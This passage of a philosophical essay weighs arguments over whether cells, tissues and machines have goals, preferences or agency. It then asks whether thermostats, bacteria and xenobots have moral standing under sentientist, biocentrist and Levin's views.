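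Almost any physicist would expect the experiment to fail. But failure would be hard to interpret, because a defender could say that heat was the wrong reward. Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency is fallible and depends on the observer's skill. The claim still has content, because repeated failures with many kinds of reward would make it steadily less likely. But anyone who takes the question seriously should say in advance how many failures would be enough to reject the claim.

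Another way to keep the word useful is to restrict it. Under Bourrat and Barron's test, a thing counts as an agent only if it could keep itself going after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. This excludes many parts of organisms.

| What someone moves | What happens | Candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|
| A human chromosome, out of the nucleus | The cell no longer copies it | No |
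| A retrotransposon that codes for its own copying enzymes (a stretch of DNA that inserts copies of itself elsewhere in the genome) | It can still persist and copy itself within the cell | Yes |
| A piece of skin | It usually dies unless it connects to a blood supply | Generally not |
| An organ | It fails unless a surgeon reconnects it | Generally not |
| A honey bee colony | It carries on, as beekeepers know | Yes |

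The test gives clear answers, but they don't fit Levin's view well. A tadpole's face would presumably fail, although its repair is one of his main examples of goal-directedness in tissue. Planarian fragments do better, since they can survive and regrow. "Keep itself going" also has to mean doing something to maintain itself, because a stone lasts wherever someone puts it. Bourrat and Barron avoid this problem by applying the test only to living things and their parts.

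### Did the ancestors of birds fly a little?

Levin and Resnik also appeal to continuity. Every adult human was once a single cell, and humans descend from single-celled organisms. Neither history has an obvious moment when a mind appeared. Attributing goals to the adult but not to the cell can therefore seem arbitrary.

DiFrisco and Gawne reject this reasoning in *Biological agency*. They deny that the wingless dinosaur ancestors of birds could fly a little, and point out that claiming otherwise would not help anyone understand how flight evolved. They add that people have used the same reasoning to argue that even elementary particles are slightly conscious.

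The analogy shows that a continuous history doesn't prove that an organism's ancestors had any degree of its abilities. But the history of flight also includes intermediate stages. Some feathered dinosaurs could probably glide or flap weakly before their relatives flew well. Feathers are older still and probably helped with warmth or display long before they helped with flight.

An ancestor of birds might have had only scales, feathers but no ability to fly, or the ability to glide. Similarly, a bacterium might have nothing relevant to a mind, part of what a mind needs, or a simple mind. The short-term memory that *E. coli* uses to follow sugar seems most like the feathers. It is a real ability, and complex minds also need some kind of memory, but having it doesn't make a cell a small mind.

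Ball accepts part of the argument, agreeing that it wouldn't help to call the earliest single-celled organisms "multicellular but in groups of 1". But he objects that DiFrisco and Gawne reserve the word "agency" for beings that deliberate, which he considers an arbitrary definition. He also writes that they regard only humans as cognitive. That description is unfair, because they allow that other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates, may qualify.

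Ball's main point is correct. Locomotion also evolved gradually, and bacteria really do move. Agency could be like flight, which early organisms lacked, or like locomotion, which many of them had in a simple form. We can't tell from evolutionary history which comparison is better, because that depends on what agency requires.

### Is it only a psychological word?

DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation. He doesn't see how to apply it where those concepts don't fit. Okasha, by contrast, said that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently to different conditions. Together these objections create a dilemma. If agency is mental, bacteria probably don't have it, and if it is just flexible behaviour, biologists can already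 call it plasticity.

The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh attribute agency to organisms without attributing thoughts to them. In 2022 they defined agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it encounters. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that agency in this sense is not "spooky" and does not involve conscious desire or intention. She thinks the hypothesis that such agency is widespread can be tested.

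This concept of agency is narrower than plasticity. A plant in the shade may grow broader, thinner leaves, which catch more light. A plant short of nitrogen may stay small and pale because it lacks material for growth. Both plants respond to their conditions, but the first response is a much clearer case of the plant helping to maintain itself. Okasha could answer that biologists already call this "adaptive plasticity". To justify a new word, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh need to show that "agency" explains something more.

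They argue that it does, because how a part behaves often depends on the whole system around it. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists can include more of the surroundings in the mechanism. A stem cell can become different types of cell depending on signals from the tissue around it, so biologists study those signals too. In a nerve cell, channels control the voltage across the membrane, and the voltage also opens and closes the channels. The state of the whole cell affects its parts, yet biologists can describe this without the concept of agency. DiFrisco and Gawne have the better argument, because a researcher who wanted to change what a stem cell became would still have to change a signal or some other part of the mechanism.

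Sultan, Moczek and Walsh also wrote that conventional approaches had made little progress in explaining complex new traits such as the vertebrate eye. One reason they gave was that natural selection can only sort variants that already exist. Svensson (2026), in *Agency in evolutionary biology*, calls this passage particularly problematic. Selection can also change which combinations of variants are likely to arise. Suppose one organism in a million carries a useful variant, and a second useful mutation occurs in one birth in a million. The mutation will arise in a carrier of the first variant about once in a trillion births. If selection spreads that variant through the whole population, the rate rises to about one in a million. The origin of complex traits is therefore a poor reason to think biology needs a concept of agency.

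Ball thinks DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival to mechanism and natural selection. He sees it as a phenomenon that arises from both, and compares it with photosynthesis. A chemist could in principle describe how particular molecules absorb light and pass on electrons without using the word, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis isn't real.

Fulda sets a stricter standard. He thinks an adequate account of agency should show both where agency fits among physical causes and why explanations need it. Ball's comparison suggests that the second requirement is too strict, because many useful scientific terms describe things that could in principle be explained at a lower level. But scientists can identify photosynthesis by its inputs and outputs without knowing the details, whereas they have no agreed way to identify agency. A word of this kind can be legitimate,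 but "agency" still needs a better definition.

The two sides also disagree about how much natural selection explains. As Ball argued about hunger, knowing that a behaviour evolved leaves much unexplained, including which way a particular hare will turn when a fox chases it. In his Quanta Magazine essay, he argues that the hare is really trying to escape, and that it didn't have this goal until the fox appeared. DiFrisco told him that talk of an organism's decisions is convenient shorthand for a mechanism, and that the mechanism itself can take context and conflicting signals into account.

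Ball and his critics seem to agree about most of the biology. Svensson suspects Ball of thinking that evolutionary theory can't explain agency even in principle, but that is hard to reconcile with Ball's statement that "Evolution builds entities that try to do things." The remaining question is whether "trying" describes something real about the hare or is only shorthand for the mechanism. Ball could accept that a mechanism produces every turn the hare makes and still say that the hare is trying. DiFrisco's objection is more convincing for simpler organisms, because "trying" may suggest abilities they don't have.

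Psychologists have shown how easily people see intentions where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Most viewers described a story, such as a large triangle bullying a smaller one. DiFrisco and Gawne warn that the same mistake can happen in biology. Ball replies that the viewers did detect real agency, because Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to tell a story, but attributed it to the shapes instead of the filmmakers.

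This is a clever reply, but the location matters a great deal when we ask whether a cell has goals of its own. Ball's own example shows how easy it is to get this wrong. He describes a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing a bacterium much as a fox pursues a hare. But phages can't swim, and they generally drift until they bump into a bacterium and attach to it. A white blood cell is a better example, because it senses chemicals from a bacterium and crawls after it.

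### Without a mark of the cognitive

In 2013 the philosophers Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison pointed out that it is easy to list cognitive processes, such as learning, memory and reasoning, but hard to say what makes them cognitive. Philosophers call the missing criterion the "mark of the cognitive". Adams and Garrison proposed that cognition has to do with acting for reasons. It is unclear whether the state of a bacterium's receptors could count as a reason. Without an agreed criterion, two people could accept every fact about a slime mould and still disagree about whether it thinks.

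Marco Facchin argued in 2023 that nobody can currently supply the criterion. One approach is to analyse the everyday idea of cognition, but he doubts that there is a single everyday idea, or that it would be much use to science if there were. The other is to look for a natural category that cognitive scientists all study. He thinks their research traditions differ too much for that, and he sees no reason to expect them to converge.

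Keijzer would tie the concept to a domain of research, and he chooses living things as that domain. He introduces the word "cobolism", modelled on "metabolism", for the ways in which an organism uses structures, processes and outside events to keep its metabolism going. A bacterium swimming towards sugar and a person shopping for dinner would both be examples. The domain includes all organisms and excludes thermostats, but only because of how Keijzer chose it.

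Chis-Ciure and Levin suggest that search efficiency may be the mark of agency, and they want to measure it in living systems. If efficient search is enough, a chess program should qualify. If the system must also be alive, the proposal excludes machines by definition, which would be odd for Levin, who thinks that composition and origin shouldn't decide such questions.

Defenders can reply that sciences often make progress without exact definitions. Biologists have studied life for centuries without agreeing on what it is. This is a good reason to continue experiments on slime moulds and flatworms, but a claim about how far cognition extends requires at least a rough account of what cognition is. The claim that goals occur at many scales is easier to test if "goal" is used in the cybernetic sense, because researchers can check whether a system corrects its errors without first deciding whether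 it is cognitive.

### Goals as a way of interacting

Levin and Resnik's definition of a goal could answer all four objections. In *Mind Everywhere*, they write that a goal exists whenever frameworks such as cybernetics, control theory and behavioural science are good at predicting and controlling a system. Saying that a tissue has a goal therefore means proposing a way to interact with it. Such proposals distinguish between systems because they work on some and fail on others. They also don't depend on the system's ancestry, whether it resembles human deliberation or whether it has a mark of the cognitive.

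This makes the claim testable, because researchers can compare the effort they put in with the result. One of Levin and Resnik's examples is leg regrowth. An adult clawed frog that loses a leg normally grows back little more than a spike of cartilage. In 2022 Nirosha Murugan, Levin and their colleagues reported that after a 24-hour drug treatment, frogs grew much more complete legs over the next 18 months. The researchers didn't have to direct each cell, because the tissue controlled most of the regrowth itself.

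A large effect from a small signal is not enough to show that a system has a goal, since entering a code can open a safe. To test for a goal, researchers could damage a leg partway through its regrowth, without giving the drugs again, and see whether it still grew into the same form.

Supporters and critics partly agree. DiFrisco and Gawne, who are critics, accept that thinking of a system as an agent can help when nobody knows how it works, but they think it stops being useful once biologists have good theories of mechanism and selection. Levin and Resnik, who are supporters, think it remains useful even then. They give the example of an engineer who knows everything about the electrons in a computer but would still understand and control it better by thinking about its programs.

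The comparison is a good argument for describing systems at more than one level, but DiFrisco and Gawne already accept such descriptions, including the voltage of a whole cell or the stiffness of a tissue. They object to goals, and a program isn't a goal. To win the argument, defenders would need a case in which researchers know the mechanism well and still find new ways to control the system more quickly by thinking about its goals. Two-headed planarians may be the best candidate so far, but thinking about chemical switches could have suggested similar experiments.

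Bourrat and Barron take a sensible middle position. They note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can help researchers form hypotheses about how something works, but may leave out critical details and lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They also separate whether such an explanation is useful from whether the system is a candidate for having goals. The explanation could therefore be useful even for a system that has no goals, which Levin and Resnik's definition seems to rule out.

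The modest reading also weakens the claim that evolution is not the only route to goals. The claim now means only that tools such as control theory work on some systems that did not evolve. That is true and undisputed, since engineers developed much of control theory for machines. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept it, and so could people who think that only living things have goals of their own.

A more interesting claim would be that tools from behavioural science work on unevolved systems that nobody designed or trained to learn. If a droplet or a ring of heated water responded to rewards, that would be a remarkable discovery however we define "goal". It would also show that Levin's advice to experiment first had worked. So far, the modest version of the origin thesis is well supported mainly for systems that people designed or trained to learn, where it is least surprising.

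### Can preferences be real and also useful?

When Levin and Resnik write that a goal "exists whenever" certain tools work, they could mean that the tools' success is evidence of a goal, or that it is all there is to having one. On the second reading, a flatworm could have gained a goal when somebody invented the right tool. A defender of this reading would probably say instead that the flatworm has a goal if the tools would work for someone who had them. This is more plausible, but it makes the goal depend on whatever in the flatworm's organisation makes the tools work.

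Dennett offered a way to keep both usefulness and reality. In a 1991 paper he argued that a pattern is real if it allows someone to describe the facts more briefly than by listing them. Suppose a slime mould grows towards the larger group of glass discs in 70 out of 100 trials. Listing each result as a one or a zero takes 100 bits. An efficient code based on the 70 per cent tendency would need about

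100 × (−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) ≈ 88 bits

plus a few more to state the tendency itself. The saving is small but real. *E. coli*'s preference for glucose over lactose is more reliable, so it would save a larger share of the bits.

A preference in the thin sense is just a reliable tendency of this kind. Defenders can therefore say without contradiction that cells and some machines have such preferences, and that describing them is useful. Critics would have little reason to object, except that "preference" may suggest more than a tendency.

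Levin often seems to treat goals as more than a helpful description. Bourrat and Barron find that his essay with Dennett sometimes shifts to treating them as real features of living systems, which they think is surprising given Dennett's usual views. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik write that cells have an "autonomous drive" to form certain structures, and that living material makes decisions in light of "preferred future states". These phrases sound like explanations of what cells do.

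A proposal for how to interact with cells can't also explain why it works. Suppose someone says that cells rebuild a leg because they prefer a complete leg. If this only means that treating cells as if they had that preference gives good results, the explanation is circular. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar complaint about using an organism's agency to explain its behaviour. To avoid circularity, a defender has to say what the preference consists of.

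Levin has also proposed a much bolder theory. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) describes his "Platonic space hypothesis", which is meant to explain unexpected behaviour in new life forms and other systems. Roughly, it proposes that bodies and machines can express patterns from a non-physical space, much as many mathematicians think numbers exist whether or not anyone writes them down. Levin wrote in September 2026 that the hypothesis had generated more pushback than any other position of his, and that time would tell whether it "pans out".

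Earlier that year, in *Mind Everywhere*, he and Resnik had written that their criticism of one rival theory didn't assume "dualism, vitalism, or any other exotic metaphysics". The two statements are compatible, because the experiments and the practical advice don't depend on the Platonic hypothesis. But the hypothesis goes well beyond the modest reading. Someone who treats goals only as useful descriptions has to explain why the descriptions work, but the organisation of cells and machines may be enough to explain it. Levin could defend the hypothesis as another tool for suggesting experiments, though his remark that scientists should "call it as we see it" suggests he also thinks it may be true.

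Defenders could make stronger claims about preferences without appealing to a non-physical space. They could say that a system has a preference if an internal state ranks the possible outcomes and helps bring about a higher-ranked one. Levin already thinks voltage patterns in planarians store a target shape. If researchers could find a state that ranks outcomes, change it, and predict which of several available outcomes the tissue would then favour, they would have good evidence for a preference that is more than a tendency. The stronger claim would also be easier to refute, because defenders could no longer say that "preference" was only a useful way to talk.

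## Do simple goals and preferences give a system moral standing?

Philosophers say that a thing has moral standing if people ought to take account of what happens to it for its own sake. A stray dog has moral standing, for example, if kicking it is wrong because of what that does to the dog. Nearly everyone thinks that dogs have moral standing and that thermostats don't, since smashing somebody else's thermostat is wrong because of what it does to the owner. Bacteria are a harder case, because they are alive, pursue goals in the cybernetic sense and have preferences in the thin sense of reliable tendencies. Xenobots, small bodies that researchers make from frog cells, are harder still.

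### If only feeling matters

Sentientism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Peter Singer, is the view that only beings that can feel have moral standing. Moosavi writes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that sentientists think only beings that can suffer or enjoy things can have interests. If they are right, a goal matters morally only when somebody would feel something on reaching or missing it.

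Pursuing a goal isn't enough to show feeling. A sleeping woman's kidneys keep the water content of her blood steady without her feeling anything. Having preferences isn't enough either. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that animals weigh different needs, such as food and warmth, in a common currency of pleasure. But as *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out, this doesn't show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure. An animal that leaves a warm nest to feed must compare hunger with cold, but a mechanism could do this without either being felt.

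The word "valence" can make a system seem closer to having feelings than it is. In *Valuing what happens*, Lyon and Kuchling (2021) say that valence and arousal make up what psychologists call core affect, the foundation of emotion. But they approach valence through biology, where an organism that can't tell advantage from harm soon dies. They offer a framework for investigating valence in any organism, and criticise emotion researchers for ignoring simple animals and organisms with no nervous system. The paper's subtitle describes this as an approach to valence and only "potentially" to affect.

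That caution is right, because other researchers define valence as something felt. *Consciousness at sea* describes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that valence is a command within conscious experience, roughly "get more of this!" or "less of this!" A bacterium that swims away from a poison clearly has valence in Lyon and Kuchling's biological sense, but a sentientist needs to know whether it also has valence in Birch's sense.

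### Could a bacterium feel?

*Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson, 2022) examines the best arguments on both sides. Thompson uses "biopsychism", a term from the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel, for the view that every organism feels, and "zoopsychism" for the view that only animals do. He works in the enactive tradition, which grew out of Maturana and Varela's idea that living things make themselves. The enactive argument for biopsychism goes roughly as follows.

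1. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, and it adjusts its activity according to whether conditions help or threaten it.
2. It therefore responds to things as good or bad for it, as *E. coli* does to sugar and toxins.
3. Responding to things in this way involves feeling drawn to them or repelled by them.
4. So every organism feels.

Thompson accepts the first two steps but thinks nobody has established the third. Being good for an organism isn't the same as feeling good to it. Nor do biologists need feeling to explain what the organism does, as long as they can explain a bacterium's swimming without it. He adds that an immune system or an insect colony may respond to conditions in the same way, yet people don't think of either as a sentient individual.

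Arthur Reber and František Baluška defend biopsychism differently. They argue that an organism without feeling could have only fixed reflexes, and that the earliest cells needed flexible behaviour to survive. But Ashby's homeostat found new connections when he joined its magnets with a glass fibre. Unless the homeostat felt something, a system can behave flexibly without feeling. Reber and Baluška also point out that some single-celled organisms stop responding to stimuli when exposed to anaesthetics that make people unconscious. Critics reply that anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so a cell may stop responding for reasons other than a loss of feeling.

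The case against feeling in bacteria is also incomplete. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that a demanding kind of learning is a marker of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn, for example, that an unfamiliar combination of colour and smell predicts food, even if the food comes after a delay, and can later revise or build on what it has learned. They find this ability in most vertebrates, some molluscs such as octopuses, and some arthropods such as honey bees. Thompson observes that even if the marker identifies conscious animals, its absence wouldn't show that an organism isn't conscious. Researchers also couldn't confirm that the marker works without already knowing which animals are conscious.

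Ginsburg and Jablonka add that people do many of the things bacteria do, such as coordinating sensing and movement, without being conscious of them. Thompson replies that a person's unconscious adjustments are part of a conscious life and may depend on it, so they are weak evidence about bacteria. For the same reason, the kidney example shows that pursuing a goal doesn't prove feeling, but not that bacteria feel nothing.

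Sometimes the disagreement depends on how bacteria look to a particular person. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considered what bacteria do and how they do it, and wrote that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson has no difficulty seeing feeling in the microbes he watched in the biologist Lynn Margulis's films, but he concludes that the case is inconclusive both ways.

Nobody has proved that bacteria feel or that they don't, but the evidence for feeling is much weaker in bacteria than in dogs. A dog has a brain built like a human one, and it yelps and guards an injured leg much as a person would. Each apparent sign of feeling in bacteria can be explained without feeling. Even a tiny chance that a bacterium feels could matter, since a course of antibiotics can kill trillions of them. How much it matters depends almost entirely on whether that chance is one in a million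 or one in a trillion, and nobody knows how to choose between those estimates.

### A good of one's own

Biocentrism is the view that every living thing has moral standing, whether or not it feels. Acid rain is bad for a maple tree, even if nobody knows the tree exists. Biocentrists say that the maple therefore has a good of its own, but they don't mean that it wants anything. Vitamin D is in a newborn baby's interest even though the baby has no desire for it.

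Some philosophers argue that even a person's welfare can't consist only of feelings. A woman whose friends secretly despise her may be as happy as one whose friends are loyal, but many would say her life is going worse. At most, this shows that feelings aren't all that matters in the life of somebody who has them, not that things can go well or badly for something that never feels anything.

Paul Taylor gave biocentrism its best-known form in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He described each organism as a "teleological centre of life", which pursues its own good in its own way. A maple grows towards light, heals over broken branches and makes seeds, all of which tend to keep it alive and reproduce its kind. Taylor argued that someone who saw organisms this way, and also held certain other beliefs, including that humans are not superior to other living things, would come to respect organisms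 for their own sake. He didn't think the first belief was enough by itself.

Taylor had to explain why a machine that pursues a goal doesn't deserve the same respect as a living thing. In a sentence Moosavi quotes, he called a machine's goals "derivative" and a living thing's "original". On his view, the thermostat's goal belongs to the householder, whereas the maple has a goal of its own.

### If a tree has a good, does a thermostat?

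Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, approach this question through synthetic organisms, which people design and build. They first explain why ordinary organisms that can't feel have a good of their own.

1. Flowers make nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to earlier flowers. Other parts of organisms also exist because selection favoured what they did.
2. A thing whose parts have this kind of history is goal-directed.
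3. Whatever helps a goal-directed thing to reach its goals is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.
4. So these organisms have a good of their own.

A thermostat meets the first condition too, because its designers selected the sensor and the switch for what they do. If steps 2 and 3 are true, the thermostat also has a good of its own. Basl and Sandler accept this result and suggest that leaving an iron pan to soak would be bad for the pan even if humans had died out.

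They consider several differences that might give the maple moral standing but not the thermostat. Pointing out that the maple is alive doesn't help unless some feature of life explains why being alive matters. Responding to the surroundings doesn't distinguish the maple either, because machines do this too, as when a computer speeds up its fan to cool a hot processor. They also reject Taylor's distinction. Farmers bred blueberry bushes to produce fruit for people, but alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes. Similarly, parents might raise a child to love music, and playing music would still be the child's own goal.

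The blueberry is an effective reply to Taylor, because the bush has a good of its own if any plant does, even though human purposes shaped its history. But the bush also makes and repairs its own parts, which computers and thermostats don't do. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) examines whether biocentrists could use the organisational account, which relies on this difference. On that account, maples, blueberries and synthetic yeast would have a good of their own, but thermostats and pans would not.

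Moosavi thinks neither account supports the conclusion biocentrists want. The philosopher Mark Bedau described a stick that floats down a river and gets pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates. The stick causes what keeps it in place, but staying there does it no good. Defenders of the organisational account can reply that the stick has no parts that maintain one another. They still have to explain why maintaining itself is good for a system, and describing the causes more fully won't do that. Moosavi prefers an account in which an organism's functions can't be reduced to facts that leave out good and bad, and admits that this version of the argument also has limits. It excludes thermostats, but a sentientist who doubts that anything is good for a tree has little reason to accept it.

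Basl and Sandler's argument should lead someone who is surer that trees have a good than that thermostats lack one to conclude that thermostats have one too. Someone who is certain that nothing is good or bad for a thermostat should instead conclude that step 2 or step 3 is false, and the argument then no longer supports the claim that trees have a good. Moosavi mentions Joel Feinberg among the philosophers who rejected the argument for this reason.

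One can accept that artefacts have a good without giving them moral standing. Dunnington, in a review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, explains how Basl later turned the argument against biocentrism. Basl still thinks that trees, corkscrews and computers have a welfare. But he thinks nobody should have to weigh a corkscrew's welfare, so he concludes that having a welfare isn't enough for moral standing, even for trees. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her possessions before she dies, and thinks she has no duty to spare them. Moosavi agrees, but points out that she would also have no duty to spare them if they had no welfare.

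It seems better to reject step 2 or step 3, because tying a thing's good to past selection also gives odd results about living things. Basl and Sandler acknowledge that a flower formed by pure chance would have no good of its own, even if it were identical to a garden flower. On this account, water wouldn't be good for the chance flower, even though it is good for the garden flower and oil is good for a corkscrew.

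### Levin on origin and composition

Levin would object to any theory that distinguishes between two identical flowers by their history. In his essay on living things and machines, he criticises the habit of attaching "moral import to composition and origin stories". He imagines people discovering computer chips and wires under their own skin. Most would be upset, he says, but they could instead conclude that chips and wires can produce the rich inner life they already know they have.

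On Levin's view, two systems that differ only in what they are made of and where they came from should have the same moral standing. This doesn't imply that every goal-directed system has moral standing, just as an employer who ignores applicants' birthplaces doesn't have to hire all of them. A sentientist can accept Levin's view and still give no standing to a thermostat or a bacterium. Levin writes that synthetic systems "may or may not have a degree of true mind", and he wants to settle the question by experiment.

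Levin's principle rules out origin and composition as the standard for moral standing, but not as evidence of what a system feels. One reason to think dogs feel pain is that they share ancestors and a type of nervous system with humans, who can report their pain. If feeling turned out to depend on some electrical property of living cells, composition would be very strong evidence.

It is less clear how Levin would get from goals to moral standing. In *Against Mind-blindness*, a talk from July 2025, he says that he wants a framework for recognising, creating and ethically relating to very diverse agents. The tools he would try on such systems include "love and friendship". But the fact that a tool works on a system doesn't explain why the system has any claim on the person using it. A pig's moral standing comes from what happens to it, not from how well rewards and punishments control it.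 Levin could say that success with the friendlier tools is evidence of a mind, and that minds are what matter. He would then need a separate argument that a simple goal-directed system has the kind of mind that counts.

Levin also says that respect for minds is "not a zero-sum game" and that people won't run out of compassion. That may be true of compassion, but protecting one thing often means harming another. A doctor can't treat a patient's infected wound without killing bacteria.

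### One thermostat, one bacterium and one xenobot

| View | Thermostat | Bacterium | Xenobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only feeling gives standing | No standing | None, unless bacteria feel | None, unless the cells or the whole body feel |
| Being a teleological centre of life leads to standing (Taylor) | None, because its goal derives from people | Standing | Standing, if it counts as an organism |
| A good that comes from selection is enough | Standing | Standing | Depends on how people made it |
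| A good that comes from self-maintenance is enough | None | Standing | Probably standing while it lives |
| A good without feeling isn't enough (Basl's later view) | None | None | None |
| Origin and composition don't count (Levin) | Depends on what experiments show | Depends on what experiments show | Depends on what experiments show |

Only one view in the table clearly gives the thermostat moral standing, and it implies that the thermostat has some peculiar interests. The thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, so turning the heating off for the summer would be bad for it, and the householder would have to weigh that harm against the money saved on gas. This is a good reason to doubt the view, although someone could reply that the thermostat's interests count for almost nothing.

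Taylor's view forbids killing a bacterium for no reason, but he allowed people to defend themselves against organisms that endanger them, so a patient could still take antibiotics. A sentientist would need no justification for killing a bacterium unless new evidence showed that bacteria feel. Even if biopsychism were true, it wouldn't support moral standing for the thermostat, because Thompson considers only organisms and sets aside the question of artificial feeling.

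The ordinary xenobot has no nerve cells, so a sentientist who thinks feeling requires a nervous system would give it no moral standing. If single cells can feel, it is unclear how many subjects a xenobot contains. Reber and Baluška think that cells in a larger organism keep their own feelings and also contribute to a shared one. On their view, cutting up a xenobot might matter both to the cells and to the whole.

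It is also hard to say what would be good for a xenobot. If its good comes from selection, then travelling is good for a xenobot designed by a program that kept the designs that travelled furthest. A round xenobot that formed by itself has no ancestral xenobots to give it a goal, but selection did shape its skin cells to cover a frog, so living as a swimming ball could count as a misfortune for the cells. If a xenobot's good comes from maintaining itself, the same ball is doing well as long as it stays in one piece, and running out of the food stored in its cells would be bad for it.
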